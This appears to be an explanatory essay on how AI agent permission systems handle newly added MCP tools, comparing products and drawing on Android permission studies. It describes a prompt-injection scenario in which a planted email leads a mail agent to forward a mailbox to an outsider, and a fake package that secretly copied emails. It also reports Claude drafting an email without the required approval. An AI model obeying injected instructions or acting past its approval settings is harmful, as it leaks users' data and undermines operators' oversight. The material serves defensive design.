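# Default-deny or warn-and-allow for new agent tools: what mobile permission research predicts

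## What is an unmapped tool, and what can a permission system do with it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is any operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. The agent's operator, the person or organisation that configures it, sets rules about which tools it may use, and a permission system applies those rules to each call. The rules cover the tools the operator knew about when writing them, but new tools keep appearing. When no rule mentions a tool, the permission system can block it, ask a person, or let it run with a warning. Phone makers have had to settle much the same question for apps, and much of the research measuring how people respond comes from phones.

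A company has an agent that helps staff with their email. The company's mail server offers the agent two tools, and the company has allowed both. `search_messages` finds and reads mail, and `create_draft` writes a reply and leaves it for a person to send. The vendor that runs the mail server then adds a third tool, `forward_mailbox`, which sends the entire contents of a mailbox to any address. This tool has a legitimate use, since someone who takes over a departing colleague's job needs the old correspondence, but it could also quickly leak all of the company's email.

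### From a call to its execution

The agent and the mail server communicate through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which servers offer tools to agents and can add or change them later. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The software that runs the agent, called the client, first requests a list of the server's tools and gives it to the model. Under the specification, each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2025). When an employee asks for a reply to the March invoice, the model outputs short structured text naming a tool and its inputs. This text has no effect until the client sends it to the server, which runs the operation and returns a result. The model then picks its next step.

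The permission check happens after the model writes a tool call and before the call reaches the server. Anthropic's *Permission policies*, which documents the company's hosted agents, lists three outcomes. "Allow" lets the call run. "Ask" pauses the session until a person answers, however long that takes. "Deny" blocks the call and sends the model an error message, so it can try another approach or report that it is stuck.

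Ordinary code does the checking. Anthropic says of its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. This matters for a mail agent because anyone can write to the company, and a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those a stranger has planted in a message (an attack known as prompt injection). An attacker's message could therefore persuade the model to ignore a rule in the prompt.

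MCP handles tool discovery and invocation, as Microsoft observes, but defines no layer that decides whether a particular call may run. The 2025 specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the design to whoever builds the client.

### Who decides

The operator decides first, by setting standing rules that allow later calls, block them or ask the user. The user, here the employee at the keyboard, answers those prompts and may also be able to set rules. Someone running an agent on their own laptop is both operator and user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) separates product-level policies, which are the same for everyone who uses an agent, from user-level ones, and argues that product-level policies cannot be enough. In its example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines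 fails both a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and one who never wants the details sent anywhere. Some of the 21 research systems it surveys let users choose "Always", "Once" or "Never", options taken directly from phones.

The tool's provider has no say in whether the tool is allowed, but it writes the description that everyone else relies on. MCP lets a provider attach hints about whether a tool only reads, can destroy something, or reaches outside systems. A tool with no hints counts as the worst case on each. In a post about these hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project notes that a provider can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. Clients must therefore treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

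Even an accurate description of a tool can mislead, because the tool's danger depends on what else the agent can do. The same post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent that combines all three can be used to steal data. The mail agent already had the first two, because `search_messages` opens private mail, some of it from strangers. The company was still reasonably safe because `create_draft` leaves the sending to a person. The new tool, `forward_mailbox`, removes that protection, which makes the existing tools more dangerous even though they haven't changed.

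### When a tool is unmapped

An unmapped tool is one that no rule, category or risk level in the operator's policy covers. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, written for an agent that looks after cloud systems, labels this state "No match", meaning that either no rules exist or their patterns do not cover the tool.

Whether `forward_mailbox` is unmapped depends on how the company wrote its rules. If the company allowed the two original tools by name, `forward_mailbox` is unmapped. If it wrote "allow everything from the mail server", the new tool has a rule and runs without anyone having looked at it. A rule such as "ask before sending data outside the company" would also cover it, if someone or something correctly recognises that `forward_mailbox` sends data outside the company. An operator with very broad allow rules will see few unmapped tools, but that doesn't mean the tools are safe.

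The tool can also arrive without any person hearing of it. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* states that a server's catalog "is not fixed", and its example code shows a server adding a reporting tool while it runs. Under the July 2026 revision, described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client is notified of a changed tool list only if it has opted in. Notices sent while the client is disconnected are not saved for later delivery. Tool lists also carry a freshness time, during which the client may keep using its old copy. The client may therefore find the new tool some time after the vendor added it, and any notice goes to the client program rather than to a person.

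No policy for unmapped tools covers a familiar tool that changes its behaviour. The email company Postmark reported a case close to the mailbox example. Someone published a fake mail package under Postmark's name, built up trust over 15 versions, and in the next version added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A rule that allowed the package's tools by name would have kept allowing them after that change.

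### Four policies for the new tool

Suppose that in the week after the vendor adds `forward_mailbox`, a manager asks the agent to forward a departing colleague's mailbox to their successor. Two days later, the agent reads a stranger's message with hidden instructions to forward everything to an outside address, and the model follows them.

Under default-deny, an unmapped tool cannot run until someone approves it. Tuesday's call fails, and the manager waits for an administrator or exports the mail by hand. Thursday's call fails too, unless the administrator has by then responded to the manager's complaint by allowing the tool without conditions. A person still makes the decision under default-deny, but it is someone outside the task, who has more time and can approve the tool with conditions, such as only for addresses within the company.

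Under ask, each call, or only the first, waits for a person's decision. The manager approves Tuesday's call in a few seconds. If the system asks only once per tool, that approval also covers Thursday's call, which sends the mailbox outside the company. If it asks every time, an employee busy with other work sees a prompt showing an unfamiliar address, and the company's correspondence is protected only if that employee reads the prompt.

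Warn-and-allow lets an unmapped tool run and shows or logs a warning. Tuesday's handover and Thursday's theft both go through at once, though an administrator may discover the theft later in the log. This could be good enough for a tool that edits documents, since someone can restore the earlier version, but nobody can recall a mailbox once it has been forwarded.

A grace period is a limited time during which the system warns and allows before it switches to default-deny. With a 14-day grace period, both calls would run for the first 14 days and neither would run from the fifteenth. Administrators can use the log to learn which new tools people use, and write rules for them before anything breaks. But the tool runs freely during the days when the operator knows least about it.

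### Two errors and their prices

A policy can go wrong by letting a harmful tool run, or by blocking or delaying a useful one. Let *p* be the share of new tools that would do harm if they ran, *H* the loss from a harmful tool, and *D* the loss from blocking or delaying a useful one. The average loss per new tool is *pH* under warn-and-allow and (1 − *p*)*D* under default-deny, if we generously assume that whoever approves tools never lets a harmful one through. Warn-and-allow has the smaller average loss only if *H*/*D* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If one new tool in a hundred is harmful, *H* has to be less than 99 times *D*. That may well be true for a tool that formats calendar entries, but it seems very unlikely for `forward_mailbox`.

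Ask also depends on the catch rate *c*, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer blocks. If each new tool causes one interruption with a loss of *a*, and the reviewer approves everything useful, the expected loss per tool under ask is *p*(1 − *c*)*H* + *a*. Suppose one tool in a hundred is harmful, a harm is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, and an interruption is a tenth as bad as a delay. The expected loss per tool is then 10*D* under warn-and-allow and 0.99*D* under default-deny. Ask beats default-deny only if the reviewer catches more than about 91% of harmful requests; at a catch rate of 50%, its expected loss is about five times that of default-deny. These figures are only illustrative, but the dependence on *c* is real. Researchers can measure how well people catch harmful requests, especially after they have approved dozens of harmless ones.

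### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. The best known is least privilege, which holds that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to inspect when something goes wrong. A program that holds permissions its task does not need is over-privileged. An agent that reads and drafts mail does not need to forward mailboxes, so by this principle it should not be able to.

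Least privilege describes what a finished set of rules should look like. A tool that nobody has yet assessed calls for fail-safe defaults, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, under which access is denied unless a rule permits it. One reason they give is that in any large system the designers will have thought too little about some objects. The other is that a wrongful refusal shows up quickly, whereas a wrongful grant may go unnoticed in normal use. The manager who cannot hand over a mailbox on Tuesday will phone the IT department within the hour, but nobody will phone to report the access wrongly granted on Thursday.

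This is a strong argument for default-deny, but the same paper also contains some support for warn-and-allow. Another of its eight principles, psychological acceptability, requires protection that people can apply routinely and correctly. A stream of refusals that staff learn to work around would not meet that requirement. The paper also discusses an early form of warn-and-allow, the idea that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes substitute for preventing it. For example, someone who knows that an enemy has seen a tactical plan can draw up a different one. Saltzer and Schroeder say that computer systems seldom rely on this idea, because it is hard to guarantee that a breach will be discovered once security is broken. They offer all of these principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

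### Why phones are a useful comparison

For over fifteen years, ordinary people have decided whether to give phone software access to sensitive resources such as contacts, location and the microphone. Phones have used several permission designs, and researchers have measured what people did under each. The mail agent's situation is similar. An outside developer writes the software, the person deciding cannot inspect it, and an update can request access that the previous version did not have. The comparison is less close for unmapped tools, because Android, Google's phone operating system, sorts its own permissions by risk before any app requests them, while nobody has ranked `forward_mailbox`.

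The two main designs differ in when the person decides. With install-time permissions, people accept everything an app requests before installing it. With runtime permissions, the app requests access when it first needs it, and the person can grant some requests and refuse others. Android used the install-time design for its riskier permissions up to version 5.1 and switched them to the runtime design in version 6.0, according to the Android Open Source Project. It still granted low-risk permissions, such as setting the wallpaper, automatically. Google's *Permissions on Android* advises developers to ask as late as possible. For example, a messaging app would request microphone access only after the user has pressed the button to send an audio message.

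Connecting a mail server and accepting all its tools at once is like granting Android permissions at install time, while an "ask" rule is like granting them at runtime. When Android switched to runtime permissions, those that people had granted under version 5 stayed in force after the upgrade until someone revoked them. Similarly, if a company adopts default-deny for new tools, every broad "allow" rule it wrote before stays in force until someone revokes it.

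## How do current agent systems treat new tools?

Agent systems have no common default for new tools. If the mail vendor adds `forward_mailbox` and nobody changes a rule, the tool will be unavailable in a ChatGPT business workspace, will need a person's approval to run in Anthropic's hosted agents, and will most likely run in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. The products also differ in what a person's approval covers.

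### Systems that hold a new tool back

In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, the built-in tools, which include a command line, default to "always_allow". Tools from an MCP server default to "always_ask" so that a tool added to the server later does not run without approval, according to Anthropic's documentation. The policy applies to every call, so `forward_mailbox` would pause the session on both Tuesday and Thursday.

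An operator can remove this protection with one setting, which switches a whole server to "always_allow". Anthropic's example does this for a server connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site. Any tool the server's owner adds after that runs without a prompt. The operator can later change the setting, but this affects only new sessions, because running sessions keep the tool configuration they started with. Anthropic also offers "auto", which no toolset uses by default. With this setting, Anthropic's server evaluates each call in context and runs it, blocks it or passes it to a person.

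OpenAI is stricter with the MCP servers that companies connect to ChatGPT. When an administrator approves a server for a workspace, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. Later changes by the vendor have no effect until an administrator reviews them and publishes an update. New tools are off by default, and changes to existing tools appear as a comparison of the old and new versions. An employee cannot approve `forward_mailbox` during a conversation.

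The weak point is that ChatGPT does not notify administrators when a server needs review. If a call fails because a tool has changed, the error message does not suggest an update. Saltzer and Schroeder expected wrongful refusals to be noticed quickly, which is reasonable if somebody sees the refusal. Here, the agent still has no tool for forwarding mailboxes, and the manager may never learn that one exists.

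For many apps, an administrator can also decide in advance how to treat new actions. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three options, which are to enable all new actions, enable only those that read, or disable them all. If an administrator hasn't decided, the default can depend on the type of workspace. OpenAI's tools for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, now offered through its Google Drive app, are off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an administrator enables them, but on by default in Business workspaces. Presumably OpenAI expects large organisations to have someone whose job is to review new tools.

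### Systems that let it run

Azure SRE Agent has the opposite default. Its operator writes rules as patterns of tool names, and the software checks the deny rules first, then the allow rules, then the ask rules. A tool that matches no rule runs unless the tool itself, or the connector that supplied it, requires approval. When approval is required, a person gets a prompt in "Review" mode, but the software approves the call automatically in "Autonomous" mode.

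Rules alone cannot turn this into default-deny. Microsoft's deny rules take priority over its allow rules, so a rule denying everything would also block the tools one wants to allow. The closest alternative is to ask about everything and allow known tools by name. This works because allow rules take priority over ask rules, although Autonomous mode would still approve every unknown tool. A real default-deny would need a hook, which is a script or model that examines each call before the rules apply and can block it.

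OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, also tends to allow new tools. Its permissions start from a profile, which is a ready-made list of allowed tools. New local installations get the "coding" profile, which, like the "messaging" profile, implicitly allows every MCP server the owner has configured. Someone who connects an MCP server for email therefore also allows any tools that server adds later, unless they add a narrower rule.

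A sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits what the agent can reach, adds its own list of allowed tools. In sandboxed sessions, MCP tools stay hidden from the model unless an entry on that list covers them. OpenClaw provides a diagnostic command for owners whose server has loaded but whose sandbox filters out all the server's tools. As with ChatGPT, the block works, but the person it affects may not be able to tell that it exists.

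### Systems that go by the provider's marks

Some systems sort new tools by the provider's hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, always requires approval for a tool marked destructive, even if the provider also marked it read-only (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer Codex setting that lets tools run if they only read data and asks before running tools that write. In this mode, Codex treats an unmarked tool as destructive and asks before running it.

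This is a sensible way to handle missing information, since users get a prompt when a provider says nothing about a tool. Vaughan points out that it encourages providers to mark their tools. However, it also rewards a provider for marking a tool read-only when it isn't. A Codex operator who doesn't want to depend on the marks can instead list each server's permitted tools by name, using a setting described in OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*. A new tool then stays unavailable until the operator adds it to the list.

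Google Cloud offers customers a rule that blocks every tool not marked read-only. A missing mark counts as "not read-only", so a new, unlabelled tool fails with an error. *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* recommends the rule for protecting important resources, partly because an agent's behaviour can change significantly when a provider adds tools. Customers have to switch the rule on, and it is coarse. On the mail server, a rule like this would stop `forward_mailbox`, but it would also stop `create_draft`, because saving a draft changes the mailbox. An operator would want to discover that in a log-only trial before enforcing the rule. The rule would also let through a new read-only tool that opened the payroll archive.

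OpenAI makes a similar distinction for the agents that companies build inside ChatGPT. Actions that can write require human approval by default, according to OpenAI's *workspace agents security overview*, but the agent's builder can change this.

### What exactly did the person approve?

When the manager approves `forward_mailbox`, what that approval covers depends on the system. OpenClaw's profiles and a server's "always_allow" setting in Claude Managed Agents cover the whole server. The exceptions that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI let operators write for individual tools are tied to the tool's name. ChatGPT's frozen snapshot ties approval to the tool's definition, which includes its name, inputs and other details that the provider has declared. A rule can also cover a tool only when it is used with particular arguments, the values that the agent fills in for one call. For example, Azure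 SRE Agent can allow a command-running tool only for commands that begin with `kubectl get`, which read the state of a computing cluster.

The table shows what happens after someone has approved the mail server or one of its tools. "Stops" means the system blocks the call or asks a person.

| Approval attaches to | Vendor adds another tool | Vendor rewrites the approved tool's definition | Vendor changes only the code behind it | Agent sends to an unfamiliar address |
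|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Tool name | Stops | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Tool definition | Stops | Stops | Runs | Runs |
| Tool name and arguments | Stops | Runs if the arguments still fit | Runs | Stops |

The manager's handover and the theft two days later use the same tool with the same definition, so only a rule about arguments can distinguish them. Azure supports such rules only for tools that execute commands. A mail tool gets a rule by name, so Azure's patterns could not express "forward mailboxes, but only to addresses within the company", which would again require a hook.

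Rules that identify tools by name are also less reliable than they look. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a tool's name be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. It warns developers not to tell such tools apart by server name, because server names aren't guaranteed to be unique. A rule can also cover less than its author expects. In OpenClaw, allowing the `write` tool also enables `apply_patch`, another tool that changes files, for compatible models, but denying `write` does not deny `apply_patch`. To stop all changes to files, an owner has to deny the whole group of file tools or list each one.

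### When the tool changes after approval

The specification also lets a server vary its list of tools by the user's credentials, but not by connection. An administrator who inspects the list may therefore see different tools from the ones an employee's agent gets.

The specification recommends, but does not require, that servers send change notices to subscribed clients. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, a server registers a tool, rewrites its description and then disables it, and each step produces the same notice that the tool list has changed. To identify the change, a client has to fetch the list again and compare it with an old copy, if it kept one.

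Some clients ignore the notice. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complains that notices have no effect mid-session. If a server reveals most of its tools only after the user logs in, the user then has to restart the session to reach them. This amounts to a short, accidental default-deny, because the new tools are unavailable until the next session. They then load along with the old ones, without anyone having reviewed them.

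In the same programmers' example, the tool keeps its name, but its new description is "Run the weekly report and email it". If a company had approved the tool by name when it only ran a report, that approval would now cover the emailing too.

Attaching the approval to the tool's definition fixes this case, as long as the provider declares the change. The fake Postmark package would be a harder case, because a publisher can add code that copies emails without changing the definition. A company that installs such a package on its own machines can stay on a version it has inspected, but one that connects to a vendor's hosted server cannot see the code and can stay on an older version only if the vendor offers it.

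A phone has more control over its apps than an MCP client has over its tools. An Android app cannot use the microphone without permission, whatever its developer writes in the app's description, because the operating system controls the microphone. An MCP client controls only whether a call goes out. The provider's server then carries out the call, using whatever access the company has given it.

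### Constant prompts or hidden review

An agent system's documented defaults can differ from how it behaves in use. Michael and Roesner examined research proposals and commercial products in the first half of 2026. They started with 30 proposals, dropped nine that did not fit, and classified the remaining 21 by how each handles three steps.

The first step is specification, in which users state what they want. They may write ordinary sentences, pick from fixed options, fill in structured rules or write program code, though some systems ask for nothing. Next comes derivation, in which the system turns that input into its internal policy. It can use the user's rule as written, have a model translate it, or have a model predict a policy from the user's request. The last step is enforcement, which may rely on ordinary code, a model that judges compliance, or the user's answers to prompts.

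Twelve of the 21 proposals are designed to reduce users' effort, eleven express their policies in a formal system, and twelve enforce them predictably, without leaving the decision to a model, but none does all three. Six treat tool providers as possible attackers, so most are not designed to stop something like the Postmark package. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, which matters when a tool changes.

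The commercial products were Claude, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. Michael and Roesner set up each in a clean environment, granted it a few permissions where possible, and gave it tasks such as drafting and sending an email under each available setting. They concluded that the products tend towards one of two extremes, in which either the user answers many prompts or a model decides in a way that the user can hardly see or control.

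ChatGPT's approach differed by mode. In chat mode, it required approval for every action that a permission governed, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, they found no permissions to set, and the agent opened Gmail freely. The finding that chat mode lacked advance approval may be out of date, or may never have applied to business accounts, since OpenAI's workspace settings now let administrators approve reading or low-risk actions in advance.

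Claude produced the most awkward result. Its users can set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without prompting the user, and the browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Users could prevent it only by blocking or disconnecting the tool. Creating a draft is about as harmless as a write action can be, and a product might be better if it openly skipped such prompts. But an operator who relies on approval prompts to catch new tools needs to know when they will appear. Codex does better here because its automated reviewer is off by default and has a visible switch, although the switch applies to every tool in the session.

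The survey covers only five products from two companies, which the researchers explored by hand over a few weeks. They did not test what happens when a tool is added to a connected server, or measure how users respond to prompts. Their warning that people will tire of prompts and grant too much is based on older research. The survey does show that "ask" on a settings page can mean different things in different products, and sometimes means that a model decides.

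### Letting a model sort new tools

A rule about consequences, such as "never send anything outside the company", covers a new tool only if something recognises what the tool does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a classifier for this, along with a study of how people supervise agents.

The classifier is part of a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the MCP server. When the server lists its tools, the proxy gives each tool's name, description and input schema to a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. The model labels what the tool can do (read, send, delete, spend and so on), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. The proxy stores these labels and applies the user's rules to them whenever the agent calls the tool. If several rules match, the proxy applies the strictest.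 If no rule matches, or the model fails or reports a confidence below 0.6, the proxy asks the user.

To test the labels, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and chose 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool independently and agreed closely. The model identified the main action correctly for 90% of the tools, against 78% for a keyword search for terms such as "delete". The model identified the complete set of actions correctly for 69% of the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine its instructions.

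Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier missed 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When low-confidence cases were sent to a person, the share of tools that should have been blocked but could pass without review fell to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The person may still approve a tool that the rule should block.

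It is hard to say how these figures would carry over to an ordinary collection of tools. Yan deliberately picked difficult tools, which should make the error rates higher than in everyday use, but 20 of the 120 tools had been used to refine the instructions, which should lower the rates slightly. Even so, a rule that misses one in nine forbidden tools is a weak defence if a missed tool can forward a mailbox.

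The labels are also unstable for difficult tools, where stability matters most. Yan had the model classify 10 clear tools and 10 difficult ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels on different runs. Because the proxy stores a tool's labels the first time it processes the tool, the rule that applies to a difficult tool from then on may depend on chance. The test used only ordinary descriptions, none written to deceive. The model receives what the provider wrote, but not the code or the arguments of a particular call, so `forward_mailbox` would get the same labels whether the mailbox was going to a successor or to a thief. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

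Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The classifier usually gave high confidence to its wrong labels, so a wrongly mapped tool seldom shows up as unmapped. With a classifier like this in front of it, even the strictest policy for unmapped tools would hardly ever apply. `forward_mailbox` would get a label within seconds of appearing and, if the label were wrong, would run under a rule meant for something else. An operator who wants a person to look at new tools therefore needs a rule that applies to every new tool, whatever its label.

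## Do phone users notice and understand permission requests?

When Android listed an app's permissions before installation, most people did not look at the list, and few of those who looked understood it well. Runtime requests are much harder to miss, and people refuse about one in six. They refuse unexpected requests more often than expected ones, but still grant most of the unexpected ones. This suggests that one person's answer is a weak safeguard for deciding whether a tool like `forward_mailbox` runs.

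### From noticing a request to refusing it

A permission request protects someone only if they notice it, understand it, believe it, care about the risk and then act, in that order. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) takes these steps from a general model of how people process warnings. If one step fails, the later ones don't matter. Someone who would cancel if they knew an app could send text messages will still install it if they never look at the list of permissions, or if they read the list but misunderstand that line.

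The researchers measured attention, comprehension and behaviour. They left out belief and motivation because most people had already failed at attention or comprehension. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. The next month they interviewed and observed 25 more in what they called a laboratory study. It took place in a coffee shop, where participants used their own phones and did not learn until the end that the interviewers studied security. At the time, Android's app store showed permissions on the last page before installation.

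In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People often overstate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 24 people find and install a shopping-coupon app, then asked what had been on the page they had just passed. Four (17%) had looked at the permissions. Another ten knew the list existed but had not looked at it this time, and the remaining ten (42%) did not know it existed. With so few people, the true share who look could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, so the close match with the survey is partly luck. Three of the ten who knew about the list but had not looked said they used to read it and had stopped, an early sign that repetition reduces attention.

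Comprehension was worse. Each survey respondent saw three randomly chosen permissions and selected what each one allowed an app to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions (3%) got them all right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many of the respondents had a rough idea of what a permission covered but didn't know its limits.

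The layout caused some of these errors. Android grouped permissions under large headings, and the permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Of the 83 people who saw this permission, 30 correctly said that the app could place calls, but 27 thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. Familiarity with the app did not help much. When the coffee-shop participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, they got 39% right on average.

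Only nine of 25 people correctly said whether that same app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Eleven wrongly believed that it could, often because they assumed that another permission, such as internet access, included this ability. One of the eleven had some experience of developing Android apps. To know that an app *cannot* do something, a person has to know that a separate permission for it exists and that the app lacks it. Android had more than 100 permissions, and hardly anyone knew them all. An employee deciding about a new mail tool has a similar problem, because the tool's danger depends on which other tools the agent already has.

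Still, some people did act on permissions. In the survey, 57% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. That figure is probably too high, since the question came after a quiz about permissions and "yes" was the first option. In the interviews, where the researchers asked for details, five of 25 people (20%) could describe such a case. One had rejected a social networking app because it might post their exact location.

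Five of the 25 people paid at least occasional attention to permissions and understood them reasonably well, but only two of them (8% of the 25) had also acted on them. Two of those who had cancelled an installation scored very poorly on comprehension, and one of them could not correctly describe a single permission. A count of refusals will therefore include some made for bad reasons.

If 17% of people look at the list, the catch rate from reading it can't exceed about 17%, even if everyone who looks understands the list and cancels every harmful installation. In the worked example for new tools, asking a person beat default-deny only when the catch rate was above about 91%. People may be more likely to look when an app seems suspicious, which would raise the limit for such apps, but it would have to rise above that 91% for asking to beat default-deny.

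Felt and colleagues saw some hope in the careful minority. Of the 25 participants, 22 read other users' reviews while choosing an app, and six had learned about an app's permissions from reviews or news reports. One person who understands a permission and complains about it publicly can therefore protect many who never check permissions. An administrator who examines a new tool once for a whole company plays much the same role.

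### What runtime requests changed

The same researchers advised against letting users accept or refuse each permission separately until users understood permissions better. Android began allowing this anyway in 2015, when it switched to runtime requests. A runtime request covers the screen until the user answers, so almost everyone notices it in some sense. It also appears in the middle of a task, which may show what the permission is for.

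Just before the change, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied what people would refuse if they could. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged every use of a protected resource and occasionally saved a screenshot when an app used one of the more sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had accessed at that moment, and said whether they would have prevented it. Participants wanted to block 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed, and 30 of the 36 wanted to block at least one.

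Nobody in that study actually blocked a request, because the phones still used install-time permissions. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) recorded real decisions. For six weeks, 157 people in the United States ran a research app on their own phones that logged each permission they granted or refused and often asked them why straight afterwards. They refused 16% of requests, and about half of them refused at least one.

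Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2017 questions on a much larger scale in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions*. They followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each and recorded about 36,000 decisions. The refusal rate was 16.7%, almost the same as in the 2017 study, but it varied widely by place, from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina and 33% in Hong Kong, where the sample was small.

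The gap between the 35% that people wanted to block and the roughly 16% they refused has at least two likely causes. Telling a researcher that one would have blocked something has no consequences, while refusing a real request may stop the app from working. The two kinds of study also covered different events. Runtime requests usually appear only the first time an app needs a permission, whereas the screenshots could come from any later use, including uses the owner knew nothing about.

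People gave mostly practical reasons for their decisions. This table shows some of the most common, as a share of the refusals or grants the researchers asked about. Bonné and colleagues let people choose several reasons for one decision.

| Reason | Bonné and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refused: the app shouldn't need this | 41% | 23% |
| Refused: I can grant it later | 40% | 27% |
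| Refused: I don't use that feature | 35% | 25% |
| Granted: I want a feature that needs it | 68% | 37% |
| Granted: I trust the developer | 32% | 23% |
| Granted: the app won't work otherwise | 24% | 25% |

These results look much better than the install-time results. People asked themselves whether the app needed the permission, which is a rough version of least privilege. Many also treated refusal as a low-risk experiment, since they could change their answer in the settings if something broke. In the 2017 study, in only 10% of cases did people say they had granted a permission to make the screen go away, though not everyone would admit to it.

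People still may not have understood what they were allowing. Immediately after granting a permission, they said they minded in 10% of cases. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers asked how comfortable they would be with a particular app having particular data, without mentioning that the app already had access. For an app with the storage permission, for example, the question was about access to the pictures on the phone. In 29% of cases people were "not at all comfortable". Some of these permissions dated from before the study, so the two figures don't describe the same decisions. But a person could easily think that "storage" only lets an app save its own files.

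Neither field study established which requests were harmful, so the refusals behind the 16% rate could include nearly all of the dangerous requests or hardly any. A low refusal rate can also come from good judgement. In the larger study, some of the people who cared most about privacy refused little, and privacy-minded participants were somewhat better at predicting what their apps would ask for. Cao and colleagues suggest that such people may choose their apps carefully and then have less to refuse. Both samples may also underrepresent the most cautious people, because everyone in them had agreed to install an app that monitored their phone.

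### Does the request fit what the person is doing?

The best evidence on users' judgement is how they treat requests they didn't expect. In the larger study, participants said after many of their decisions whether they had expected the request. They refused 12% of the requests they had expected and 27% of those they had not. The difference held for every type of permission the researchers compared. After they controlled for country, permission type, stated privacy attitudes and other factors, the odds of refusal were still about 3.4 times as high for an unexpected request.

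Surprise affects whether people grant a request, but they still granted 73% of the requests that surprised them. The effect may be weaker than it looks, because people were asked whether they expected a request after they had decided on it, and someone who has just refused a request has a reason to say it was unexpected.

Responses to the 2015 screenshots followed a similar pattern. Participants wanted to block 149 requests, 79 of them because they thought the app did not need the access for what it was doing. One participant could not see why an app "would do anything with SMS". Participants wanted to block 49 of the 149 because the data was private, whether or not the app needed it. When they were willing to allow a request, they usually thought the app needed the access for its main function, such as a weather app using location.

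People form these expectations mainly by using an app. Cao and colleagues also asked participants, at installation, which permissions they thought the new app would need. Only 20% of guesses and requests matched for location, the best case, and only 7% for phone access. Most errors were permissions that people expected but the app never requested. Among requests for which the researchers had answers from both times, a quarter were unexpected at installation but expected when they appeared. This is an advantage of asking during use, and it suggests that someone who approves a whole mail server on the day they connect it will have little idea what its tools will do.

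In the 2017 study, participants refused 43% of location requests from travel and local apps but only 11% from communication apps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply grant requests that fit an app's purpose, because one would expect travel apps to need location more. Bonné and colleagues take the difference as evidence that an app's function influences decisions, but there were few travel requests, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

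### Is the app in view?

An app can use a permission long after the user has put the phone away. During the week with modified phones, 75% of all permission checks happened when the user had no visible or audible sign that the app was running, and 60% happened with the screen off. Most of these checks were trivial, such as whether the phone had a network connection. But apps also looked up the user's location thousands of times a day, almost always out of sight.

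Users wanted to block 43% of the requests from apps running unseen in the background, compared with 29% of those from apps that were on screen or gave some other sign of running. They correctly guessed what the background apps were accessing 29% of the time, compared with 44% for the visible apps.

Systems that ask once and remember the answer can make the wrong decision later, because a user's answer may depend on context. Wijesekera and colleagues compared pairs of decisions by the same person about the same app's use of the same permission. The two answers matched only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. When the app's visibility was also the same both times, they matched 84% of the time. People's preferences were fairly stable, but they depended on whether the app was visible, which the permission did not mention. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017),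 which tried to predict people's decisions, likewise found that the app in the foreground and the requesting app's visibility were the most useful signs that the context had changed.

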